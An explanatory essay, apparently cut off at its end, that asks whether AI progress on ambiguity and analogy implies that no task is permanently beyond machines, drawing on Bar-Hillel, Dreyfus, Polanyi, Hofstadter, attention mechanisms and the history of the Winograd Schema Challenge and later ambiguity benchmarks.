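# Will AI keep improving at ambiguity and analogy, and is any task permanently out of reach for machines?

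## What exactly is being claimed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do what people do by thinking, such as translating a letter or proving a theorem. For about as long as the field has existed, sceptics have claimed that such machines would never manage certain tasks, often citing ambiguity and analogy. A word, sentence or request is ambiguous when it has more than one reasonable interpretation. An analogy matches two situations by the relations within each, even if their parts look very different. People resolve ambiguities and draw analogies all day with little effort, but computer programs did both badly for decades.

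The systems of 2025 and 2026 do much of both, and some observers draw a large conclusion from it. Their argument has four steps:

1. People thought that only humans could handle ambiguity and draw analogies.
2. Machines now do both routinely.
3. So machines will go on improving across all domains, though with delays.
4. So no task is permanently out of reach for machines.

Each step needs its own evidence. The first is about the history of opinion, so we can mostly settle it with old books and papers, though opinions change. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, chess was long a proxy for thinking and lost much of that status after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If analogy now loses status in the same way, part of the disagreement over step 2 will be about what words mean.

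Otherwise step 2 is a matter of measurement. Step 3 is a forecast, which requires some knowledge of what drives and slows progress. Two abilities are also weak evidence for a claim about all domains, especially because people picked these two after machines had become good at them. Step 4 covers every task and all future time, so extrapolating a trend can't establish it.

### Four ways to be unclear

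The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) separates several sources of double meaning. The simplest is a single word, such as "bat", which can mean a flying mammal or a wooden club. Another is sentence structure. A "superfluous hair remover" can be a remover of superfluous hair or a hair remover that nobody needs, depending on which words belong together. Pronouns can also be ambiguous. "Everyone loves his mother" may mean that each person loves his own mother or that they all love one particular man's mother.

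Missing detail, usually called underspecification, is strictly not ambiguity, though people lump the two together in everyday speech. If someone with three sisters says she is visiting "one of my sisters," her words have a single clear meaning but don't specify which sister. Similarly, an order for filet mignon doesn't specify whether the meat should be cooked or raw. Bringing it raw would be a mistake for a waiter but not for a butcher given the same order.

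People often don't notice ambiguity. "Someone is in a car accident every ten seconds" could mean that the same person keeps crashing, but listeners don't consider that reading. So handling ambiguity requires both choosing the intended reading when the context makes it clear and noticing when the context doesn't, so as to ask. A machine could be very good at the first and poor at the second.

### Analogy as a mapping of relations

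Dedre Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983) presents what is probably the best-known theory of analogy. It distinguishes attributes, which belong to one object (the sun is yellow), from relations, which hold between two or more (the planet revolves around the sun). Her main example is the comparison of an atom to the solar system. The listener pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron, discards attributes such as the sun's color, and carries over the relations, concluding that the electron revolves around the nucleus and that the nucleus attracts it.

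Only some relations carry over in an analogy. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planet, but only the difference in mass helps the listener understand atoms. Gentner explains this with a "systematicity principle": people prefer relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones. Mass, distance, attraction and orbit depend on one another. In the solar system, the attracting force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. In the atom, charges replace masses in the same formula. In both cases the lighter body accelerates more, so it circles the heavier one. If the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would revolve around it. Temperature plays no part in this system, so people leave it out of the analogy.

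The theory also distinguishes analogy from other kinds of comparison. Another star with planets is literally similar to the solar system, because both attributes and relations match. A sunflower merely looks like the sun. "The atom is a central force system" is an abstraction, because it applies a general concept that has no concrete details, such as the sun's colour, to discard. The boundaries between these kinds are gradual. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people also learn from analogies. They may keep the shared structure as a general schema, and they project onto the less familiar situation things they had known only about the familiar one.

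Mapping is the core of analogy, but analogy also involves retrieval. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025), a review of research in psychology and language technology, lists the two as separate processes. Someone thinking about planets must recall atoms before comparing them, and people are bad at this when the things being compared have little in common on the surface. A test that supplies both halves of the comparison leaves retrieval out, so success on it shows less about analogical ability.

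### The machines and the tests

The machines here are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network, in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the fragment that came next and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that fragment more probable. It repeats this over a vast body of text. To write, the software picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and runs the formula again. Developers usually train the network further on instructions and on ratings of its answers, so that it responds to a question, where the raw version might have continued with more questions. The basic training doesn't teach ambiguity or analogy separately, so the model learns about them there only to the extent that this helps it predict text.

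A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. During this training, the model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or pieces of code. Correct answers are rewarded, which makes the kinds of steps that led to them more probable. Writing out steps lets the model try one interpretation of a puzzle, find that it fails and try another. This takes more computing per answer, and the steps may not accurately show how the model reached its answer.

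A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Its weakness is that a system can sometimes take a shortcut, getting the right answer without the ability the test was meant to measure. Petersen and colleagues give the example that many items in the best-known English analogy benchmarks depend on grammar, as in "try is to trying as *x* is to what?" If *x* is the invented verb "zoop", the answer is plainly "zooping", though "zoop" means nothing. A rule about word endings is enough to solve the item. The questions may also have appeared in a model's training text. A high score therefore supports step 2 only if somebody has ruled out such shortcuts, for instance by changing the problems or writing new ones. A low score can also mislead, since a faulty answer key can count correct answers as wrong.

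### From steady progress to "no task"

People often combine steps 3 and 4, as Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He imagined human competence as a landscape with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion and social interaction on the peaks. He compared advancing computer performance to water slowly flooding this landscape. At the rate of the time, he thought, the peaks would be submerged within another half century. He also allowed for delays. By his account, AI stalled from 1960 to 1990 while its researchers used machines of about one million instructions per second, even though computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful.

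Step 4 does not follow from step 3, however long we wait, although the image suggests that it does. Suppose that machines master one more task each year from an endless list, starting with the second task. The number of mastered tasks grows without limit, but no machine ever does the first. Even if human jobs make a finite list, steady progress must exhaust it only if "progress" means that machines keep mastering new tasks until none remains. That definition assumes in step 3 what step 4 was supposed to prove. Progress in the usual sense of rising scores can continue forever below a ceiling, as in 90, 95, 97.5 and so on towards 100. Conversely, a proof that machines can never do one particular thing would leave nearly all of step 3 intact.

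Those who believe step 4 therefore need another premise. Moravec's is that computers are universal machines, whose potential covers a boundless range of tasks. A universal machine can run any program, but that does not show that a program exists for every task. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, offered a different premise in a speech at the University of Toronto. As quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*, he called the brain "a biological computer", asked why a digital one could not do the same things, and concluded that AI will do everything people can do. This argument does not depend on the trend, so a century without progress would not refute it, and years of progress would not make up for a false premise. Sutskever's own views show that the two questions are separate, since The Decoder also reports that in late 2024 he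 thought the earlier recipe of scaling models up had reached its limits.

Even if his argument is sound, it covers only what humans can do. Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *Human ≠ AGI* that humans are not general intelligences, so a machine that matched them in everything would still fall short of "every task". A task that neither humans nor machines can ever do is a counterexample to step 4 as stated, but it does not show that humans have an ability machines will always lack.

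Step 4 is also structurally ambiguous. It could mean that for each task, someone could build a machine that does it, or that one machine could do every task. The first, weaker reading is enough to support the claim that no task is permanently out of reach, and it is the one to test.

### Four senses of "out of reach"

People who disagree about limits are often using the phrase in different senses:

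- Not done today: no machine currently does the task. One working demonstration ends the matter.
- Out of reach in practice: the task is possible for a machine, but not with the methods or resources available. Better methods or more money may change this, or may take very long to do so.
- Out of reach in principle: no machine could ever do the task, whatever its design, data or computing power. Only an argument from logic, physics or the nature of the task can establish this. Repeated failure cannot.
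- Excluded by definition: the description of the task calls for a human being, so a machine's performance does not count however good it is.

The last two are easy to confuse. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) had to distinguish them when they surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They told respondents to ignore aspects of tasks where being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member. A machine might weigh evidence better than any juror and still not be allowed on a jury. That exclusion is not evidence about what machines can do, and a legislature could change it.

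The survey also separated feasibility from adoption. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it in less than a year if it chose to. So a task can be feasible even if nobody has found it worthwhile to get a machine to do it.

### What counts as a task, and as doing it

The question "Can a machine do this?" can't be answered without a standard, and the standards in use differ a good deal. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an older survey that asked experts about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. The surveyors later thought they should have specified "most".

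Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, distinguish three levels of intelligence. As Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, summarises them, the lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues hold that leading language models already meet the first two levels. Someone who requires the third can accept all their evidence and still deny that AI has human-level intelligence. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, also grades AI capabilities by level. It places interpreting context appropriately in communication at level 4 of one of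 its scales, and so treats handling ambiguity as a matter of degree.

It also matters whether the claim is about tasks or occupations. Grace and colleagues asked one group of researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked another group the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the answers should have been close. The survey team could not explain the gap of about seventy years, but suspected that the wording of the questions had an effect. The forecasts were made in 2023 and are now outdated, but the gap is still a reason to be careful with any claim about "every task".

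Perfect reliability is the strictest standard, and choosing it can change the verdict on the same machine from "not yet" to "never". Suppose, with invented figures, that a system gets 20% of cases wrong and halves its error rate every year. After one year it matches an average person, who gets 10% wrong, and after five it beats an expert, who gets 1% wrong. Like the expert, it never reaches zero errors. Small error rates also add up over long jobs, so a machine can be excellent at every step and still be unreliable at the whole job. If a job has a hundred steps and the machine does each one correctly 99% of the time, it finishes without a mistake in only about 37% of attempts, assuming the errors are independent and nobody corrects them.

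## Why were ambiguity and analogy thought to be beyond machines?

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the early 1950s, made the best-known case that machines could not handle ambiguity, after spending years trying to help them do it. He reckoned that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world spending more than half his working time on machine translation. By the end of 1958, the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time researchers. After visiting most of the American groups, Bar-Hillel concluded in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) that many were pursuing the wrong goal. He thought machines could help translators, but that fully automatic translation as good as an experienced human's was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether".

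### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to that survey, based his argument on the sentence "The box was in the pen." In his example, a little boy called John has been looking for his toy box and finds it there. Suppose "pen" can mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. If the target language has a different word for each, a translator must choose, and anyone who knows English chooses the enclosure without noticing that there was a choice. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

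More context helps less than one might expect. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum did much to start research on machine translation, had proposed looking at N words on either side of the ambiguous one, and wrote that the meaning becomes clear if N is large enough. Bar-Hillel answered that it becomes clear to intelligent readers. Nothing in John's story states which kind of pen it was. Readers work it out because they know roughly how big writing pens, toy boxes and playpens are. Macklovitch (1995) points out that they must also reason with this knowledge, by recognising that a thing has to be smaller than whatever contains it.

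Another of his examples shows a limit of programs that only track which words occur near each other. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words. A program that picks the French word *plume*, the writing tool, because "inkstand" is nearby will translate the first sentence correctly but mistranslate the second, where "pen" means an enclosure.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that somebody should give the machine the missing knowledge. He thought this would require a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". He argued that people know, in a certain sense, infinitely many facts, because anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

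But nobody stores all those facts, as he said himself. People store one and infer the others when they need them, and a program can also work out that eight is less than nine. He granted that a machine might draw such inferences and retreated to the smaller objection that nobody had seriously proposed a way to make it draw them when a person would. That may have been true of research in 1960, but it doesn't show that no such program is imaginable.

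The assumption that people would have to enter the knowledge by hand turned out to be wrong. Bar-Hillel never states it outright, but he writes of a machine "supplied with" an encyclopedia as well as a dictionary. A language model is instead trained on text, without a hand-entered table of sizes, and that text includes many sentences in which people put toys in boxes, lift children out of playpens and lose pens in drawers. Training adjusts the model's numbers to predict such sentences, and the adjusted numbers also reflect, at least roughly, what fits inside what.

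Bar-Hillel had considered learning. In *Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1953) wrote that fully automatic, accurate translation would take storage for "trillions of bits of information", programs that improve by learning, or some combination of the two. This describes language models rather well. A model with a hundred billion adjustable numbers, at sixteen bits each, takes up 1.6 trillion bits, and all of those numbers are set by learning. In his 1960 survey, he repeated that machines which cannot learn will never translate consistently well, though he also warned against overrating statistics gathered from texts. Although he had identified learning as what was missing, Bar-Hillel (1962), in *The Future of Machine Translation*, called speculation about learning machines "premature" at best and predicted that the quality of machine translation would never approach that of qualified humans.

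Bar-Hillel's argument about diminishing returns has a similar flaw. A dictionary might allow a machine to translate a twenty-word Russian sentence in tens of thousands of ways. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three possible renderings for each of the other four, only 81 versions remain (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). But the remaining words are the hard ones, and he expected them to take many times the effort of all the others, with a few per cent "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort". This is plausible if people have to write special rules for each hard word, but much less so if a system learns the easy and the hard words by the same procedure.

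His premises therefore support only the claim that good automatic translation was out of reach in practice with the methods of 1960, not that it was out of reach "altogether". His point that resolving ambiguity takes knowledge of the world still holds, and later researchers built it into a test for machines, the Winograd schemas. The point also applies to sentence structure. In "slow neutrons and protons", a physicist can usually tell from background knowledge whether the protons are slow too.

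Bar-Hillel also gave a practical warning that still applies. Some groups were content to aim for smooth translations that were right about 95% of the time. He thought this dangerous, because fluent text gives readers few clues to which sentences are wrong. He preferred a machine that offered several translations whenever it could not determine which was right.

### Dreyfus on what rules leave out

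The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the box and the pen in a much broader attack on artificial intelligence. His paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, was *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965). It reviewed work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and in most of these he found early success followed by stagnation. He mocked the idea that any success counts as progress towards the goal, since by that standard the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. As The New York Review of Books observed, he rejected the principle that complex problems only need more of what worked on simple ones.

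Dreyfus thought that each field had stalled where people use a kind of information processing that programs lack. His first example is a chess player who, thinking aloud, says that he notices an undefended rook and only then begins to work through possible moves. People consider fewer than a hundred positions when they analyse a move, so the player can't have found the rook by checking every piece and its defenders one by one. Dreyfus credits "fringe consciousness", the marginal awareness we have of a ticking clock that we notice only when it stops. Cues from all over the board make one area look promising without the player attending to any of them. Dreyfus argued that if the player were instead searching the board unconsciously, and the search were fast and accurate, it would go on to find the best move, and the player wouldn't have to switch to slow conscious counting.

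People can also tell the essential from the inessential. The AI pioneers Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had written a program that planned its solutions to logic problems by first ignoring unimportant details. It had twelve rules for transforming formulas. Eight were "essential", such as reducing "P or P" to "P", and four were "inessential", such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P". But the programmers had sorted the rules themselves before the program started, and Dreyfus thought the sorting was the part that took insight. A machine that cannot tell the essential from the inessential will also struggle with analogies, because comparing the atom to the solar system requires seeing that the sun's mass matters and its colour does not.

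Tolerance of ambiguity means leaving a meaning as vague as the occasion allows. "Stand near me" may mean "press up against me" when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, or "stand a mile away" when one scientist says it to another at the nuclear laboratory in Los Alamos. Even in context the phrase is imprecise, but precise enough to get the right result. Dreyfus thought a computer would first have to remove the ambiguity altogether.

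Perspicuous grouping, which Dreyfus derived from the other three, is the ability to recognise a pattern without going through a list of its features. People recognise a face or an artistic style in this way, even when the example is distorted or incomplete. By contrast, he thought computers recognised patterns roughly as certain brain-injured patients do, who can identify a triangle only by counting its sides and recalling that triangles have three.

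Dreyfus argued that a programmer could not simply list everything relevant to a problem. His example was betting on horses. Age, jockey and past performance are usually enough to go on, but occasionally the decisive fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A machine that examined every such possibility would never finish, and one that excluded some would sometimes miss what mattered. He also saw a vicious circle in language, because the meaning of each word depends on its context, which consists of other words whose meanings are equally unsettled. A machine that needed definite meanings could not settle any word without first settling the others.

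The circularity can be resolved by starting with a guess and revising it. For example, suppose x = 1 + y/2 and y = 1 + x/2. Each number depends on the other, but one can guess zero for both and recalculate repeatedly. Both become 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, approaching the solution, 2. Language models do something loosely similar. Each layer of the network revises the numbers that represent a word based on the words before it, so no word needs a final meaning at the start.

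### A body and a situation

Dreyfus's deeper argument is that what is relevant depends on a person's goals, which in turn depend on their needs. But people often first feel a need as a vague dissatisfaction, and find out what they wanted only when something relieves it. A programmer therefore can't enter the goals as finished data. Learning words raises the same problem. If a teacher points at a table and says "brown", a child may take this to mean the colour, the shape or the table itself. Following Wittgenstein, Dreyfus argues that the child can tell which is meant only by taking part in activities whose purposes it shares with the teacher.

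In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus also asked whether a digital computer can simulate the body's part in intelligent behaviour, and concluded that if it can't, AI is "doomed from the start". According to the abstract of *Mind Over Machine* (1986), he did not consider AI fundamentally impossible. He thought a machine with human-like intelligence would need a body and a social upbringing more or less like ours.

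There is good evidence that these arguments apply only to programs made of explicit rules, and not to neural networks. The summary of the 1965 paper says that progress in the hard areas must await "computers of an entirely different sort", whose only prototype is the brain. Dreyfus quotes with approval the mathematician Claude Shannon, who wanted a computer that worked naturally with patterns and "vague similarities", and whose individual parts had no easily described function. That description fits a neural network fairly well. Dreyfus also writes that only a computer programmed to learn about the world could understand and translate a natural language. In a later essay, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart separated a school of AI based on logic and problem solving from one that simulated neurons and relied on learning and statistics. Sharkey complains that Dreyfus ended up too receptive to the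 second school.

Other passages support the broader reading. Dreyfus writes that learning a language already requires the human abilities in question, so "an appeal to learning cannot be used to bypass the problems". He also says that a digital computer lacks ambiguity tolerance "by definition". Neural networks mostly run on digital computers, so his claim should apply to them too. And a language model has no body or upbringing like ours.

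His conclusion probably went further than his reasons supported. He showed how hard it is to write rules about words, goals and relevant facts. He then concluded that digital computers could not cope with vagueness because they handle only definite pieces of information. But a network performs definite operations on numbers, and numbers can represent vagueness. For example, a program can give one reading of a sentence a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and use both in later steps.

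Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical information-processing system, including the brain. He objected on practical grounds that nobody knew the equations and that the calculation would take far too long. He left it to experiment whether sheer speed could "bludgeon through" where people use more elegant methods, as it later did in chess. He was less cautious in his table of intelligent activities, which lists "None" as the kind of program suitable for riddles, for translating a natural language and for recognising distorted patterns.

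In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, mocked Dreyfus's 1965 paper for reviving "the old game of generating curious arguments" for and against AI. One of the arguments in Dreyfus's paper is certainly weak. Dreyfus wrote that nobody had even suggested how a machine could tell the essential from the inessential, and concluded that the ability seemed to be uniquely human. But a method may exist even if nobody has thought of it. The same objection applies to Bar-Hillel's use of the word "imaginable".

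The argument from the body is harder to assess. Language models can do a good deal with language without having a body. But they learn from text by people who do have bodies, so a defender of Dreyfus can say that the models still depend on those people's bodily experience. If so, they should do worst on subjects that people have written little about, such as many physical skills.

### Knowing more than we can tell

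Dreyfus took part of his account of the fringe from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. Polanyi's best-known remark is that we can know more than we can tell. Most cyclists, for instance, keep their balance without being able to explain how. Economists later called this Polanyi's paradox and used it to predict which jobs computers could take.

The most influential version of the argument appears in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. They reasoned that a computer follows rules that a programmer has spelled out, so it can replace people only in "routine" tasks, for which somebody can write down the rules, such as record-keeping and repetitive assembly. They thought nobody could state the rules for truck driving, medical diagnosis, legal writing or persuasion, though they expected computers to make people more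 productive at the problem-solving tasks in this group. On this account, computers can't take over a job if nobody can describe how to do it, however easy people find it. Most people find reading a friend's handwriting easier than long division, for example, but its rules are harder to describe.

Engineers had run into this obstacle decades earlier. Dreyfus quotes the pattern-recognition researchers Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who noted that people often don't know how they classify things. A machine could therefore get adequate features to look for only from a human programmer, and its success depended on the programmer's ingenuity. Selfridge and Neisser could "barely guess" how anyone might lift this restriction. Yet Dreyfus also mentions a program that generated and evaluated its own features, although it recognised only five letters.

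Learning from examples gets round the paradox because people can give a machine the right answers without explaining how they reached them. To make a machine that reads handwritten digits, they collect thousands of images and label each with the right digit. After enough training on these, a network also correctly classifies most digits that were not among the examples. Basic training on text doesn't even need labels, since the next word in the text serves as the answer.

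Polanyi's remark is still true of people, and in a way it is now true of machines too, because engineers can't simply read a rule off millions of learned numbers. But it no longer shows which tasks machines cannot do. Autor, Levy and Murnane's reasoning was sound for computers that follow explicit rules, but that premise doesn't hold for machines that learn.

To learn a skill, a machine needs examples, or at least some way of scoring its attempts. A mechanic can feel that a bolt is about to break, but text and pictures capture little of that feeling. To teach it to a machine, somebody would have to record the forces on the wrench or let a robot break a lot of bolts. This could be slow and expensive enough to put the skill out of reach in practice, though not in principle.

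### Hofstadter's change of mind

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, regards analogy as the core of thinking rather than a special technique for puzzles and speeches. In *Surfaces and Essences* (2013), he and the psychologist Emmanuel Sander argue that people form and extend all their concepts by analogy. A child first uses "mummy" for one person, then sees that other children have mummies too, and may eventually understand what a motherland is. At each step the child matches a new situation to familiar ones. If they are right, ambiguity and analogy are closely related, because choosing a sense of "pen" partly means seeing which earlier situations the present one resembles.

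Hofstadter studied analogy with tiny letter puzzles, and his group wrote a program called Copycat to solve them. In one puzzle, ABC changes to ABD, and the solver has to change XYZ in the same way. The obvious rule is to replace the last letter with its successor, but Z has none. One could start the alphabet again and answer XYA, or replace the last letter with D and answer XYD. A more elegant answer is WYZ. The solver pairs Z, the end of the alphabet, with A, the beginning, and so matches the two strings in opposite directions. Replacing the last letter with its successor then becomes replacing the first letter with its predecessor. No stated rule makes this answer correct. The solver has to sense which features of the original change to keep and which to alter, and Hofstadter doubted that rigid machines would have this fluidity any time soon.

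Hofstadter explained why in *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 podcast interview with Amy Jo Kim. When he learned to program, around 1960, the slightest typing error could ruin a program. AI seemed to him the art of making such rigid systems behave as if they were fluid, a goal that felt "infinitely far away". He expected it to take hundreds of years before anything came remotely close to a human mind, but he never saw a reason why computers could not, in principle, rival human intelligence.

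As late as 2022, Hofstadter was unimpressed by GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. In The Economist, he described nonsensical questions that he and a colleague, David Bender, had asked it. When they asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, it gave a date in October 2016. Hofstadter concluded that the model was clueless about being clueless. The answers show that it failed to reject false assumptions, but they don't show whether it was unable to or just tended to answer any question as asked.

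By the time of the interview with Kim, he sounded very different. He called it traumatic when "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He now thought that machines might soon be far more intelligent than people, perhaps in five to twenty years, though he also admitted that he had no idea when. He still found mistakes, such as a recent ChatGPT proof that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, which is false for *n* = 1. But such nonsense was becoming rarer, and much of the output was coherent.

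His test for meaning was still whether words correspond to things consistently and over a long time. If they do, he holds, we have to grant them some meaning. In the 1960s he wrote a program that produced random sentences, and decided that its words meant nothing because they did not track anything in the world. He thought that the new systems had begun to pass the test. Their design also surprised him, because signals travel through the networks in only one direction, and he had not expected depth from that. The depth is a little less puzzling given that a language model adds each word to the text and then processes the longer text again, so its output does return as input.

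Hofstadter's reversal is good evidence that his old timetable was wrong, but weak evidence that machines draw analogies as people do. He had thought about the subject for some sixty years and plainly disliked his new conclusion, so wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation. But the successes he listed to Kim were in chess, Go, translation, answering difficult questions and poetry, and he did not mention any test of analogy. He also did not admire everything machines produced. In July 2023 he published an essay in The Atlantic about a text that GPT-4, a successor of GPT-3, had written in his name about why he wrote his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He complained that it sounded nothing like him and got his reasons wrong.

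## Can machines now handle ambiguity?

Language models can now usually find the intended reading of an ambiguous sentence when the context makes it clear, as in Bar-Hillel's story of the box in the pen. They do poorly when the context leaves the meaning open, mostly picking one reading without telling the user that there are others.

### How context changes the representation of a word

A language model represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers. At first, "pen" has the same list whether it means a writing tool or an enclosure. The network then passes the lists through many layers, often dozens. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other words into each word's list.

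The layer first computes three shorter lists from each word's list: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents the kind of information that would help to interpret the word, the key represents the kind of information the word can supply, and the value represents that information itself. To update the list for "pen", the layer compares the query for "pen" with the key of each word it can draw on. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products to get a score, which is high when the query and key match well. The layer converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, multiplies each word's value by its weight, and adds the results to the list for "pen". Training sets the numbers used to compute the queries, keys and values.

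In a toy version with invented figures, the list for "pen" has only two numbers, one for the writing tool and one for the enclosure, and starts as (1, 1). An early layer has already added information from "box" to the list for "in", which now reflects that a box is inside whatever comes next. In a later layer, "pen" has a score of 2 with "in", 1 with "box" and 0 with "was". The layer raises the number *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. It then divides each result by their total, 11.11, to get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the value of "in" is (−1, +1) and the other two words contribute nothing, the list for "pen" becomes (1 − 0.67, 1 + 0.67), or (0.33, 1.67), so the number for the enclosure is now the larger one. In a real model, the lists have thousands of numbers, most with no meaning that anyone can name, and each layer does many such calculations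 in parallel.

The model also has information about each word's position, so it can tell apart Bar-Hillel's two sentences about the pen and the inkstand.

Pronouns are a little different, because most chat models let a word draw only on the words before it. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large," the word "it" comes before "large", so the model would process "it" the same way if the sentence ended in "small". The model has to resolve the pronoun later, when it processes "large" or answers a question about the sentence, and can then draw on the trophy, the suitcase and the failure to fit together. Attention makes this possible, but getting the right answer depends on training, so only tests can show how well it works.

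### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The sentence about the trophy comes from the best-known test of this kind, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed around 2010. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis on language understanding contains the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", they take it to mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers must be using what they know about councils, protests and permits.

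*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) tells the history of the test. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two and in what the pronoun refers to. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A clue that doesn't depend on the changed word, such as which noun is nearer to the pronoun, gives the same answer for both sentences, so it is wrong for one of them. A program that relies on such clues will score about 50%, no better than guessing.

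The rules also exclude pairs that a program could solve without much knowledge. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is too easy because pills can't be pregnant. So is "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast," because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text.

For some years the test looked very hard. At the organisers' 2016 contest, no program did much better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result to 2018, at 57.1%. Kocijan and others reached 72.5% in May 2019, and Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90.1%, close to human accuracy, that November. Sakaguchi's team used RoBERTa, a network trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on pronoun problems.

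Sakaguchi's group doubted that such scores reflected common sense, because it is hard to keep word associations, like the one between "racecar" and "fast", out of the problems. Kocijan and colleagues point out that the rule against these associations never specified which texts to check for them. Sakaguchi's group therefore built a larger test, WinoGrande, with about 44,000 problems written by paid online workers. A program then removed the problems that a simple classifier could solve from statistical associations alone. On the rest, by the group's own figures, the best systems of the time got at most 79% right and people got 94%. The gap suggests that shortcuts had inflated the earlier scores, but it may also overstate the systems' weakness, since the filter removed the problems that this kind of network found easy.

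Kocijan and colleagues concluded that solving Winograd schemas does not prove commonsense reasoning, let alone intelligence. Several people had warned them of this. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Ernest Davis, who had composed most of the schemas, that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for the test without solving the problem of understanding. This prediction held up better than his timetable for AI as a whole. The researcher Eduard Hovy thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably crack the test, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance.

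Their verdict concerns what the test shows about reasoning in general, but the scores are still evidence for the narrower claim that machines can pick the intended reading. Bar-Hillel said that no imaginable program could do this, so even a program that relied on a clever trick would refute him if it worked on new sentences. The main doubt is whether the test sentences were new to the machines, because the standard set of 285 has been on the web for years. Davis wrote another 60 schemas in 2015 that were still unpublished when the history appeared, and a good score on those would be stronger evidence.

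### Noticing that there is a choice

Each sentence in a Winograd schema has one natural reading, and ideally readers don't notice a second one. A high score therefore doesn't indicate whether a machine notices when a sentence really could mean two things.

Early tests of this were discouraging. *AmbiCoref* (2023) tested five systems specialised in working out what pronouns refer to, using sentences with clear pronouns and similar sentences with ambiguous ones. People react differently to the two kinds, but four of the five systems treated them almost the same way.

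Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested general language models with AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 examples annotated by linguists, in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*. They identified ambiguity by its effect on what a sentence implies. For instance, only one reading of "Ann saw the man with the telescope" implies that the man had a telescope. The models had to recognise such cases and write out the different meanings. Human judges accepted only 32% of GPT-4's rewritings, compared with 90% of those in the dataset.

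GPT-4 is now several generations old, so that figure is out of date. *Trick or Neat* (2025) tested other models on AmbiEnt and on a new set of altered sentences, and most still struggled to identify ambiguity. Some had a "yes bias": they tended to call any sentence ambiguous when asked. A model that always did this would get a perfect score on a test with only ambiguous sentences, so a test of whether a machine can recognise ambiguity must also include clear sentences and count the false alarms.

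### When is it worth asking?

An assistant that notices a request is unclear still has to decide whether to ask or guess. Asking takes the user's time, so a sensible assistant will often guess. A simple rule is to ask when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the harm it would cause, is greater than the inconvenience of asking.

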